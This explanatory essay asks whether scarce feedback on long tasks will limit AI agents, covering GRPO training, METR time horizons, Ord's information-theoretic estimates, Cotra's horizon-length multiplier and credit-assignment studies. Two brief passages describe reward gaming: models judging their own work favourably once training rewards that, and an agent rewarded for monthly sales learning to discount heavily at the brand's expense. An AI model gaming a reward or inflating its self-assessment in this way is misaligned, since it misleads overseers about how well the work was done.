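# Will scarce feedback on long tasks limit what AI agents can do?

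## The argument that feedback will run short

An AI agent is a model, now usually a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It uses tools such as a command line or a web browser and chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Developers improve agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes actions more likely when they led to higher reward. This method depends on feedback, meaning any information about how good an action or a result was that can improve later behaviour. Some writers on AI expect feedback to become a bottleneck, a factor that limits the speed or extent of progress even when other inputs grow, because developers now want agents to handle work lasting weeks or months, and a task that long produces a result to judge only rarely.

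### How an agent learns from one task

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bug report about a function that silently drops something when it merges two tables of data. To turn the report into training material, developers build a container, a sealed-off computing environment that holds the project's code, its test suite and the usual programming tools. The agent receives a prompt with the report and an instruction to resolve it. It searches for the function, reads the file, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages, changes the lines again and submits a patch. This typically takes 15 to 50 actions. The whole run, from prompt to submission, is one attempt (also called a rollout, trajectory or episode).

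After the attempt, a program runs the project's regression tests, which check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A single score given at the end of an attempt is called an outcome reward, while a process reward scores intermediate steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for agent training that allows both.

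A single reward of 0 or 1 is hard to learn from, because it might reflect the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the attempt. So the agent tries to fix the same bug perhaps 8 to 16 times, and training compares the attempts with each other. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the "advantage"

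$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each passing attempt gets about +1.62 and each failing one about −0.54. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that everything the model wrote in the two passing attempts becomes a little more likely and everything it wrote in the other six a little less. Then it moves on to another task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same loop for a commercial coding model, though Cursor skips the division and adds rewards for things like coding style.

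This is crude because every step of an attempt gets the same number, so a pointless ten-minute detour in a passing attempt gets reinforced along with the fix. Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the outcome. Plain GRPO does little of this and relies on the detours averaging out over many attempts. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPROUT* that this wastes the attempts on the hardest tasks, which take the most compute, even when most of their steps were correct.

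### Three kinds of length

People who discuss "long tasks" may have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure of a task's length is human task length, the time a skilled person needs to do it. It underlies the best-known measure of agents' abilities, the time horizon, which the nonprofit evaluator METR estimates for successive models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on each task in a collection, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50% (or 80%, for a stricter version). A two-hour time horizon therefore means that the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks that take human experts two hours. It does not measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also does not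 count a string of short tasks as a long one. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Another measure is the number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, regardless of how long they take. In practice the count also depends on the agent, since one agent can write in one attempt what takes another twenty rounds of trial and error.

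The third is the elapsed time until the result is known, which may bear no relation to the other two. An agent could draw up a shop's new price list in five minutes and a handful of steps, but the owner would need a season of sales to learn whether the prices were good. A mathematical proof can take a specialist months to write and a proof-checking program only minutes to check.

The bottleneck argument relies on human task length, the number of steps in a task, and the wait for results. Published trends mostly track the first. The difficulty of credit assignment depends on the number of steps. The wait for results and the compute each attempt uses determine how many attempts fit into a year of training. The three quantities usually rise together, but a model whose time horizon has doubled has not necessarily had to train on feedback that is twice as slow.

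### The premises

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made the argument briefly in a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that an agent learning to do office work on a computer would have to work for two hours before anyone could see whether it had done the job right. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* later gave a fuller version. The argument's premises are as follows.

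1. Skill at long tasks needs feedback from long tasks.
2. As tasks lengthen, fewer attempts fit into a given budget of time and computing power.
3. As tasks lengthen, each outcome says less about which decisions caused it.
4. No cheap substitute for real feedback from long tasks is good enough.

If all four hold, agents will improve more slowly at long tasks than at short ones, or will stop improving.

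Premises 2 and 3 are the stronger ones. Premise 2 is close to arithmetic, but it matters only if the learner needs many attempts, as today's models do. A founder can learn from a single failed product launch, whereas the later Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that models in training learn from examples a millionth as efficiently as humans (a loose figure, but nobody thinks the gap is small). The budget isn't fixed either. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that laboratories may be getting far more out of the chips they already own by fixing bad bugs in their training code.

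Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives the standard illustration of premise 3. When an attempt gets only a single final score, one wrong tool call in the third turn draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) adds that a pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt ran. It cites the writer Steve Newman's remark that an agent learning to manage month-long projects would gain a single bit each month. The essay also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. Graded scores can carry more than one bit, and bits differ in value. The bit that records whether an attempt succeeded is worth knowing, unlike most of the bits in a hasty internet comment.

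The main disagreement is over premises 1 and 4. The leading laboratories are in effect betting against premise 1. They expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of different environments, to learn a general ability to keep going through errors and ambiguity, and to apply it to projects far longer than any it trained on. Patel considers this an open empirical question but is inclined to doubt it, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, remarked that a model may get worse when it has to handle longer stretches of text than it saw in training. The remark is weak evidence for a general rule because, as Chen and colleagues insist, how much text a model can take in at once is independent of how many decisions a task requires. Patel also acknowledges that he may be reading too much into the remark.

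The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed premise 4 in the comments under the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Greenblatt argued that people at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly, often without an outside verdict, and that an agent could train on its own assessments in the same way. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, especially once training rewards them for judging it favourably, and they learn less from each example. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. If so, premise 4 may hold for one generation of models but not the next. The other possible substitutes for outside feedback are finer scoring of steps, simulated practice, and splitting long tasks into short ones, and the argument holds only if all of them fall short.

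### Two hours of coding and a year of running a company

A checkable task is one whose result a developer can score quickly and reliably, for instance by running tests. A judgment task is one where people dispute what counts as good, assessing the result is expensive, or the result arrives only much later. A task can therefore be a judgment task even if nobody will dispute its result. For example, an agent being trained to advise a political campaign would have to wait months to find out who won the election.

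For a coding task that takes a programmer two hours, a developer can start a thousand identical copies of the container and have an agent attempt the same missing feature in each. The tests finish in minutes. If training needs a hundred rounds of attempting and updating, and each round takes the full two hours, training takes a little more than eight days. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay calls such tasks "grindable" and argues that being grindable matters as much as being checkable. Ordering goods from an online shop, for example, is easy to check, but the shop will block a thousand bots practising at its checkout.

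If an agent's task is to run a company for a year, a hundred rounds of attempts would take a century. Running copies of the agent in parallel would help somewhat by allowing more attempts per round, but each round would still take a year, and each copy would need its own staff and customers. The market would also change between rounds, so the agent would face a somewhat different task each time. At the end of a year, it would be hard to tell whether a good profit was due to the agent's hiring in February, its pricing in June, or a competitor's bankruptcy that the agent had nothing to do with.

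A year of running a company provides much more than one bit of feedback, though. Weekly sales, complaints, resignations and late deliveries all provide signals during the year, and human managers act on them without waiting for the annual accounts. But these signals can mislead. Heavy discounting lifts this month's sales but may ruin the brand, and an agent rewarded for monthly sales will very quickly learn to discount. So the company case depends more on how far anyone can trust the early signals, which is a question about premise 4, than on the length of a year.

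### A ceiling, a drag or a gap

"Feedback will limit agents" can mean at least three things of quite different strength, and they predict different data.

The strongest version of the argument is that beyond some task length, agents stop improving because successful attempts are too rare to learn from. Time horizons would then level off and stay level even as spending and computing power kept rising. Such a ceiling is hard to predict because the early part of a curve that will flatten looks just like exponential growth. METR warns that when such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small changes in the data can produce wildly different final levels. Steady growth up to some task length is good evidence against a ceiling at that length, but very little evidence against one a hundred times higher.

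A weaker claim is that scarce feedback slows progress without stopping it. Time horizons keep growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last because it requires more computing per reward. Data on time horizons could fail to show this effect. A laboratory that spends ten times as much on each successive doubling might keep the doubling time constant. Goedecke suggests that a model can also become more capable without a large increase in training, by giving up less easily or keeping more in its working memory, and this too could mask the effect. A proper test would need the cost of each doubling as well as its date. A slowdown alone wouldn't settle the question, because a shortage of chips would also cause one. A shortage of feedback should slow progress first on tasks where attempts are slowest and most expensive.

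In the third version of the argument, agents improve quickly on checkable tasks, which a test can score, but stay behind on judgment tasks, leaving a lasting gap. Suppose agents have a time horizon of 100 hours on checkable tasks and 5 hours on judgment tasks, and both double every six months. The twentyfold ratio never shrinks, but agents still reach any given level of skill on judgment tasks about 26 months later. For the gap to be a lasting limit, that delay has to lengthen, which means time horizons must grow more slowly on judgment tasks than on checkable ones.

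METR's main collection of tasks can't show this by itself, because METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The evidence has to come from work that people assess, or from the marketplace. A gap there could still have other causes. For example, agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen have had much less material to learn from than agents that write code, and an hour of video fills about a million tokens (the word-sized units in which models process their input). A test can distinguish these explanations. If scarce feedback is what holds agents back on some website, letting them practise thousands of times on a faithful copy of the site should close most of the gap.

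## Why longer tasks allow fewer attempts

### Dividing a budget of tokens

Suppose a laboratory sets aside $10^{13}$ tokens for reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable figure because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly that many tokens of text, as estimated by Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning. The laboratory can run $10^8$ attempts if each uses $10^5$ tokens, but only $10^5$ attempts if each uses $10^8$ tokens.

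GRPO, the training method from the previous section, compares several attempts at the same task. At eight attempts per task, the laboratory's hundred thousand attempts cover only 12,500 tasks. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail on about 92% of those tasks ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$), and the model learns nothing from them. That leaves fewer than a thousand tasks it can learn from. At the same success rate, the laboratory with short tasks would have nearly a million.

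Laboratories seldom publish the length of their training attempts, so Ord uses public figures for finished models. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model on much longer tasks, it allowed about 16 million tokens per task, including everything the model read. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of them. In these tests, o3 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. If the number of tokens an agent writes grows in proportion to human task length, a month of work (167 working hours) would take about 110 million, so the $10^8$ case is roughly a month-long project. This proportion may not hold for newer agents, since an agent that spends less time repeating itself without progress writes fewer tokens.

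The computing power available for training frontier models is also growing, by about 3.6-fold a year according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of an older forecast. Better algorithms make each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year, for a combined 10.7-fold gain. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every three to seven months. If it doubles every seven months, task length grows about 3.3-fold a year, and growth in computing power alone would keep the number of attempts roughly level. If it doubles every three months, task length grows sixteenfold a year, which exceeds even the combined gain. These comparisons assume that training tasks lengthen as fast as agents' abilities grow, and that efficiency gains carry over to long attempts. Still, they suggest that a shortage of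 computing power depends on how fast it grows relative to task length, and could ease in one year and worsen in the next.

### Twelve rounds a year

Extra computing power doesn't make a slow outcome arrive sooner. If each outcome takes a month, a model can go through at most twelve successive rounds of learning in a year. A laboratory could start a million attempts in January, but they would all use the January model, and none could build on what the others found.

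AI Futures Project observes that playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. A million copies of the agent could split that into 10,000 hours each, or about fourteen months, so for games the obstacle is mostly money. Money can't buy that many attempts at founding a company or fighting a war, two of AI Futures Project's other examples.

Whether twelve rounds are enough depends on how much the model has to learn. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning on language models often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, but taking a model from barely able to do a task to nearly perfect requires a few hundred to a few thousand. At one step a month, ten steps take ten months and three hundred take 25 years. A year of monthly outcomes might therefore improve the model noticeably, but it probably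 wouldn't make the model nearly perfect.

A laboratory could try to get around the limit by starting a new batch of attempts every day. After the first month, results would arrive daily and the model would change daily, but each batch of results would come from a model about thirty updates out of date. Older game-playing systems learned from such stale attempts without trouble. Reinforcement learning on language models is far more sensitive, according to the same essay, and even moderately stale attempts can make it unstable or stop progress. Even if engineers solve that problem, a lesson from one attempt still can't affect the outcome of another until a month later.

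Some of the month may be the agent's own working time, which faster hardware can shorten. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a forecast of the computing needed to train "transformative" AI, Cotra (2020) imagined a model spending the equivalent of several years on a theorem or a novel in only a few hours of real time. Cotra added that people could be involved for only a tiny share of such training, because they don't speed up.

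Suppose a 30-day task consists of 20 days of the agent's work and 10 days of waiting for other people. An agent ten times faster finishes in 12 days, so it can complete about 30 successive rounds in a year instead of 12. Even an infinitely fast agent would need 10 days per round and complete about 36 a year, so further increases in speed add fewer and fewer rounds.

The remaining delays come from waiting for events in the world. Cells in a laboratory dish divide at their own rate, a retailer has to wait until winter to learn whether its winter coats sell, and a regulator may take weeks to answer a letter. An agent that designs crop trials could plan ten thousand plots in an afternoon but would still get only one harvest a year. Cotra noted that in cases like this the agent needs to act only at the start, which could make training much cheaper because the agent isn't running while it waits.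 This reduces the number of tokens per attempt but not the wait for the harvest. A task can therefore allow many attempts at once but few rounds of learning from the results.

Delays caused by people are easier to shorten than those caused by biology. A committee that meets monthly could meet weekly, and a company could have another agent review the first one's work. Where a good simulator exists, a developer may be able to skip the wait altogether.

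### Bits per attempt

Information theory measures a result by how uncertain it was beforehand. For a pass/fail result with success probability $p$, the average information in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of one bit when $p$ is 50%. At 10% it is about 0.47 bits, and at 1% about 0.08. At 1%, each failure provides only about 0.014 bits because it was expected, while a success provides 6.6. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also yields only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that this could hamper developers trying to turn a fairly reliable agent into a very reliable one.

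In the example above, $10^5$ long attempts at a 1% success rate provide at most about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. $10^8$ short attempts at a 50% success rate provide at most 12.5 megabytes.

Ord compares this with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text and gets feedback on every token. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. Later in pretraining, the model can guess most of the text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits. By contrast, an attempt as long as R1's provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at a task like o3's provides less than one bit per million tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of computing by a factor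 of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, yet reinforcement learning clearly works. Ord argues that it teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that the shortage of information limits the range of skills a model learns. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at Go, or at individual Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, training on long tasks could still produce agents that excel at those tasks, but they would have fewer abilities they weren't trained for. Laboratories hope that practice on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, which would then be less likely.

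In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data for its reasoning models and found that a performance gain that takes 100 times more computing when the model is in use typically takes 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning. Laboratories could make such increases at first because they started from a very low base, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The first objection seems right, since Ord's ratio is based on a single company's models. The second matters to anyone who takes the ratio to mean that these gains will always cost as much as they do now.

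Patel argues that a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from pass/fail results, so pretraining must first get it to succeed reasonably often. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) also doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from a given amount of training data, and thinks developers have mostly widened and improved the data instead. Long tasks make both problems worse, because first successes are rare and attempts are too expensive to waste.

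Ord and Patel both acknowledge that bits about success can be worth more than bits about ordinary text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* develops this point into a fuller reply, arguing that most of the information in pretraining has little to do with succeeding at any particular task, whereas the single bit at the end of an attempt is entirely about success. Its best evidence comes from training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token. This gives feedback on every token, so by a simple count of bits it should work far better than reinforcement learning on the same attempts, but in practice it works less well. The comparison is imperfect, since imitating successes also discards whatever the model could have learned from its failures, but it still shows that the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model will improve.

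The essay, which calls itself speculative, adds that a few well-aimed bits are enough only when the model is already close to being able to do the task. No amount of pass/fail scoring would realistically teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the work they want from it, until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Suitable text is plentiful for long software projects, because programmers record their changes and their arguments about them, but few company founders record a year of decisions in comparable detail. A kilobyte of results could therefore improve a model a lot at long software projects but very little at running a company.

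### Horizon length as a multiplier

To quantify the effect of slow feedback, Cotra's 2020 report defined "effective horizon length" as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Delayed feedback lengthens the effective horizon, as do rare or noisy rewards, outcomes that depend on luck, and rare but very important situations. Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds, each of which is the model's equivalent of one second of human thought.

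The horizon then enters the cost of training as a plain multiplier:

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the computation the model uses per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the amount of experience, measured in horizons, that a model with $P$ parameters (adjustable numbers) needs. Cotra's example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. It would have 3 billion parameters and use $10^{11}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per subjective second, and it would take an hour of play to tell whether a change had helped. With Cotra's values of 1,700 for $K$ and 0.8 for $\alpha$, training takes about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million. If a minute of play were enough, training would cost about $3 million.

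For transformative AI, Cotra considered almost any horizon from one second to many years plausible, and divided the range into three:

| Horizon | Range (subjective time) | Median | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP |
| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | $10^{38}$ FLOP |

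The main argument for a long horizon was based on the human ability to learn new skills quickly. Evolution presumably selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so finding out whether one learner is better than another might take about as long. But parts of a long task can be quick to learn. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat strong human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in short fights made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

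Cotra also tried assuming that a fraction $q$ of the training data goes to the fastest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next fastest, and so on up to skills that play out over 32 years. The overall horizon is 15 minutes if $q$ is 0.8 and 4.4 years if $q$ is 0.2. Nobody knew the right value of $q$, and Cotra called horizon length the largest source of uncertainty at that point in the analysis.

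### Testing the multiplier

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of this idea on a simple task. At each step, an agent saw a random handwritten digit, named it, and immediately received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Its answers did not affect the digits that followed. The researchers made the learning algorithm act as if rewards might be delayed, so it credited each reward to a stretch of earlier answers as well as to the answer that earned it. They varied the length of this stretch, $h$, from 1 to 256 steps and measured how many digits the agent needed to see to reach 99% accuracy.

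The number followed a straight line that didn't start at zero:

$$\text{samples needed} \approx a + b\,h$$

The constant $a$ is the number of samples needed to learn to recognise digits at all, and $b\,h$ is the number of extra samples needed to work out which answers earned which rewards. Both depend on the size of the model and the accuracy required. If $a$ is 100 times $b$, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 100 only doubles the samples needed, but lengthening it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies them by about fifty. Cotra's plain multiplier is therefore right only when the horizon is long enough for $b\,h$ to be much larger than $a$. Hilton and colleagues said it was unclear whether any realistic task reaches that point. The line fitted less well for short horizons and large models. At the very shortest horizons, a slightly longer horizon reduced the number of samples needed, probably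 because of imperfect settings.

The differences were larger between real games and the toy digit task. Using a model of a given size efficiently took about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of one step. Horizon length is a plausible cause, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. The digit experiment also left out much of what makes long tasks hard, because its steps were independent and the agent never had to search for a rare success. Every model started from scratch, and Hilton and colleagues expected pretrained models to need fewer samples.

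More recent work has used the finding without settling how far it extends. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites it in support of a training method for language agents that adjusts the permitted number of steps to the agent's current skill. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues could predict the results of training runs with up to 100 times more computing in two game environments. But they still say that reinforcement learning in general lacks a guiding principle for predictable scaling.

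*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, casts doubt on using the multiplier to make forecasts. On a naive reading, running a company has a feedback loop up to 100 million times longer than balancing a pole on one's hand, and should take that much more training to learn. But a developer can do most of the training on short tasks, so the naive figure is too high by an unknown amount. The researcher calls the review's conclusion weak and allows that the multiplier might still hold for each phase of training separately.

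Cotra's forecast was badly wrong, mainly because she underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress. It centred on the 2050s, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers no longer plausible. Cotra expected effective computing (chips and algorithms together) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. According to the review, the choice of horizon hardly mattered, because the middle case of hours to days lay close to the average of all the others.

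Faster growth also makes a long horizon less of an obstacle. Cotra's short and long cases differ by a factor of ten million. Closing that gap takes about thirteen years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about seven at 10.7-fold. Cotra's formula counts only computation, so neither figure includes time spent waiting for real-world results.

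## Why outcomes become harder to trace to decisions

Even if a laboratory could run as many attempts as it wanted, it would still have to work out which of an agent's decisions to encourage. Premise 3 of the bottleneck argument is that this gets harder as tasks get longer. How much harder depends on how the steps combine to produce the reward and on how many different situations the agent can get into.

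### One total for a hundred purchases

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients ("policy" is the field's word for an agent's way of choosing actions). For an attempt of $H$ steps that ends with reward $R$, the method computes

$$R \times (g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_H)$$

and averages the result over many attempts. Each $g_t$ is the direction in which to nudge the model's weights to make the action at step $t$ more likely (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of that action's probability). The same $R$ multiplies every term, so good actions stand out only in the average, because they turn up more often in attempts that end well.

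To see how many attempts this takes, imagine an agent that places $H$ orders, each with its own pair of possible suppliers. One supplier in each pair earns the agent £1 and the other loses it £1. The agent picks at random and sees only its total profit at the end. Let $x_t$ be $+1$ if it picked the better supplier for order $t$ and $-1$ if it picked the worse one, so that $R = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_H$. What training learns about the first order comes from the product

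$$x_1 R = 1 + x_1(x_2 + \dots + x_H)$$

The 1 is the signal, and it doesn't depend on the number of orders. The terms after it are noise from the other orders, with a mean of zero and a variance of $H-1$. Averaging over $N$ attempts reduces the noise to a typical size of $\sqrt{(H-1)/N}$, so the signal is twice as large as the noise after $4(H-1)$ attempts. That is 36 attempts for 10 orders, 396 for 100 and 3,996 for 1,000. If the agent could see the profit on each order separately, one attempt would be enough to evaluate every choice.

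The same 396 attempts provide evidence about all hundred orders at once. But going from 100 orders to 1,000 takes ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long, so the computing needed rises about a hundredfold.

If every order involves the same two suppliers, the number of attempts needed no longer grows with $H$, because the agent practises one choice $H$ times per attempt and the extra practice cancels out the extra noise. Every step also used the same skill in the handwritten-digit experiment by Hilton and colleagues. The extra samples it needed grew in proportion to the horizon, but those samples were digits, which correspond to steps here rather than attempts. Long tasks therefore need the most attempts when their steps call for many different skills, as running a company does.

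When profits are added up, a mistake only lowers the total, but in many tasks it can make the whole attempt fail. A bug fix, for example, passes the tests only if every necessary part is right. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it succeeds about 60% of the time on 10 steps, 8% on 50 steps and 0.6% on 100. In a simplified model of this kind, *h1* (2025) proves that training directly on full-length tasks requires exponentially more attempts per update as $H$ grows. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their success rates should fall more slowly than these percentages.

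### The same credit for every step

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes noise from differences in task difficulty, but not noise from the other steps in the attempt. In the purchasing example, the mean total is already zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{H}$, then shrinks the average push on each choice to $1/\sqrt{H}$, or a tenth for 100 orders.

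With all-or-nothing rewards, most of the actions that training discourages are correct. A failed 50-step attempt at 95% accuracy per step contains 2.7 mistakes on average, so training makes about 47 correct actions less likely along with the mistakes. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* calls this "credit misattribution". Training on successful attempts makes the correct actions more likely again, but only if some attempts in the group succeed.

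Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability $p$:

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

At a 5% success rate, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 34% for a group of 8 and 81% for a group of 32. Even a mixed group can mislead. If one attempt in 32 succeeds, its advantage is about +5.6 and each failure's is about −0.18, so a single lucky attempt dominates the update, including any detours it took.

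Pu and colleagues nevertheless think that people blame rewards given only at the end of a task for problems that come from using too few attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which an agent writes code to run errands. The model got up to 50 turns per attempt and only a pass or fail at the end. Its success rate on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. Training on groups of 8 attempts at the same task instead of 32 lowered the success rate by 16.4 percentage points, although it also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter. Giving partial credit for passing some of a task's tests lowered the success rate by 1.8 points. The same approach raised a smaller model's success rate at fixing real software bugs from 31.3% to 47.9%, with up to 80 turns per attempt.

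This is good evidence that rewards given only at the end can work over dozens of steps. The AppWorld run used 2,880 attempts per update for 90 updates, or about 260,000 attempts at only 90 different tasks. At the $10^8$ tokens per attempt estimated earlier for a month-long project, that many attempts would use $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ tokens, more than twice the budget in the previous section's example. So larger groups are a practical remedy for noisy credit mainly when each attempt uses few tokens.

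### When a verdict at the end is enough

The arithmetic so far concerns one family of methods, and a more sophisticated one might do better. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a learner that receives only the total reward can keep up with one that receives the reward for each step. The answer depends on coverability, which measures how well a single fixed mix of situations and actions can represent those that any of the agent's possible strategies might encounter.

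A combination lock with ten dials shows the difference. The lock opens only when all ten digits are right, and the reward arrives at the end whether or not the dials give feedback along the way. If each dial clicks when the digits so far are correct, the learner is in one of two situations at every dial (right so far, or not) and can easily try all ten digits in both. Without the clicks, every sequence of digits is a separate situation, and by the last dial there are a billion of them.

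Where coverability is low, end-only feedback is nearly as good as step-by-step reward. Chen, Jia and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best strategy after a number of attempts that grows roughly as

$$\frac{C \, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is the coverability coefficient (lower means easier to cover). This guarantee is worse than a comparable one for step-by-step rewards by a factor of only about $H$. To find out where in an attempt the value arises, the algorithm follows a promising strategy for one step and then hands over to a fixed reference strategy. It repeats this with a handover after two steps, after three, and so on to the end. An extension achieves the same efficiency when the only feedback is which of two attempts was better, which is often all that people can offer on judgment tasks.

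The gap can also be exponential, even in a short task. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the learner already knows what each action leads to and has to discover only the rewards, which depend on $d$ unknown numbers. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough if the learner sees the reward after each step, but if it sees only the total, any algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially in $d$. Doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the number of attempts in the first case and squares it in the second.

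Two rewards can each rise or fall steadily with the agent's choice, and so indicate which choices are better, yet cancel each other when added. The total is then flat almost everywhere, and the learner has to find by chance the small region where it varies. In $d$ dimensions, there are far too many choices to cover by trial and error. How much this cancellation hinders learning depends on whether the learner can sample the relevant situations and choices. If it can't, it has to generalise from the simple form of the individual rewards, which adding them up can destroy.

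Feedback at the end of a task should work well for an agent filing expense claims, which keeps seeing the same few screens, but the head of a company hardly ever faces the same situation twice. A language model may still recognise a new situation as similar to old ones. The theorems don't settle how much that helps, so it has to be tested empirically. They also describe only what is possible in principle, using an algorithm that must solve a very hard optimisation problem at every round. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that a simpler method, which estimates the reward for each step from the totals and explores using those estimates, can get stuck and never gather the data it needs, however many attempts it makes.

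### Sudoku with more empty cells

A month-long project usually requires harder thinking than an hour-long one, as well as more steps. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the number of steps from the difficulty of the thinking by constructing tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning that differ only in how many actions they require. They could lengthen a Sudoku puzzle by leaving more cells empty. They also used Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, and an online shopping task. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an index entry on the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, with further checks on a version with 4 billion parameters and on commercial models including GPT-5-mini.

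Kim and colleagues found that adding steps alone made training severely unstable. The agent rarely stumbled on a full sequence of correct actions, and when it failed, training penalised its good actions along with the bad ones. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that performance eventually collapsed in training on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells, but not on shorter ones. This is more direct evidence for premise 3 than ordinary benchmarks provide, because harder reasoning can't explain the result.

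Reducing the number of decisions stabilised training. One way was to let the agent fill several cells in one turn (a "macro action"), which worked better when the agent chose how many to fill than when the number was fixed. Another was to reward subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three block. Agents trained this way also handled longer tasks than they had practised on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalisation. WisPaper describes a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could solve puzzles with 45.

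Better accuracy on each step would explain this. An agent that is right 95% of the time fills 45 cells without a mistake in about 10% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time does so in about 64%. However, the agents that coped with more of the same steps struggled when a puzzle called for a solving technique they hadn't met in training. Running a company for a year involves many decisions that don't arise in a shorter project, so the Sudoku result only partly supports the laboratories' bet that skill from short tasks will carry over.

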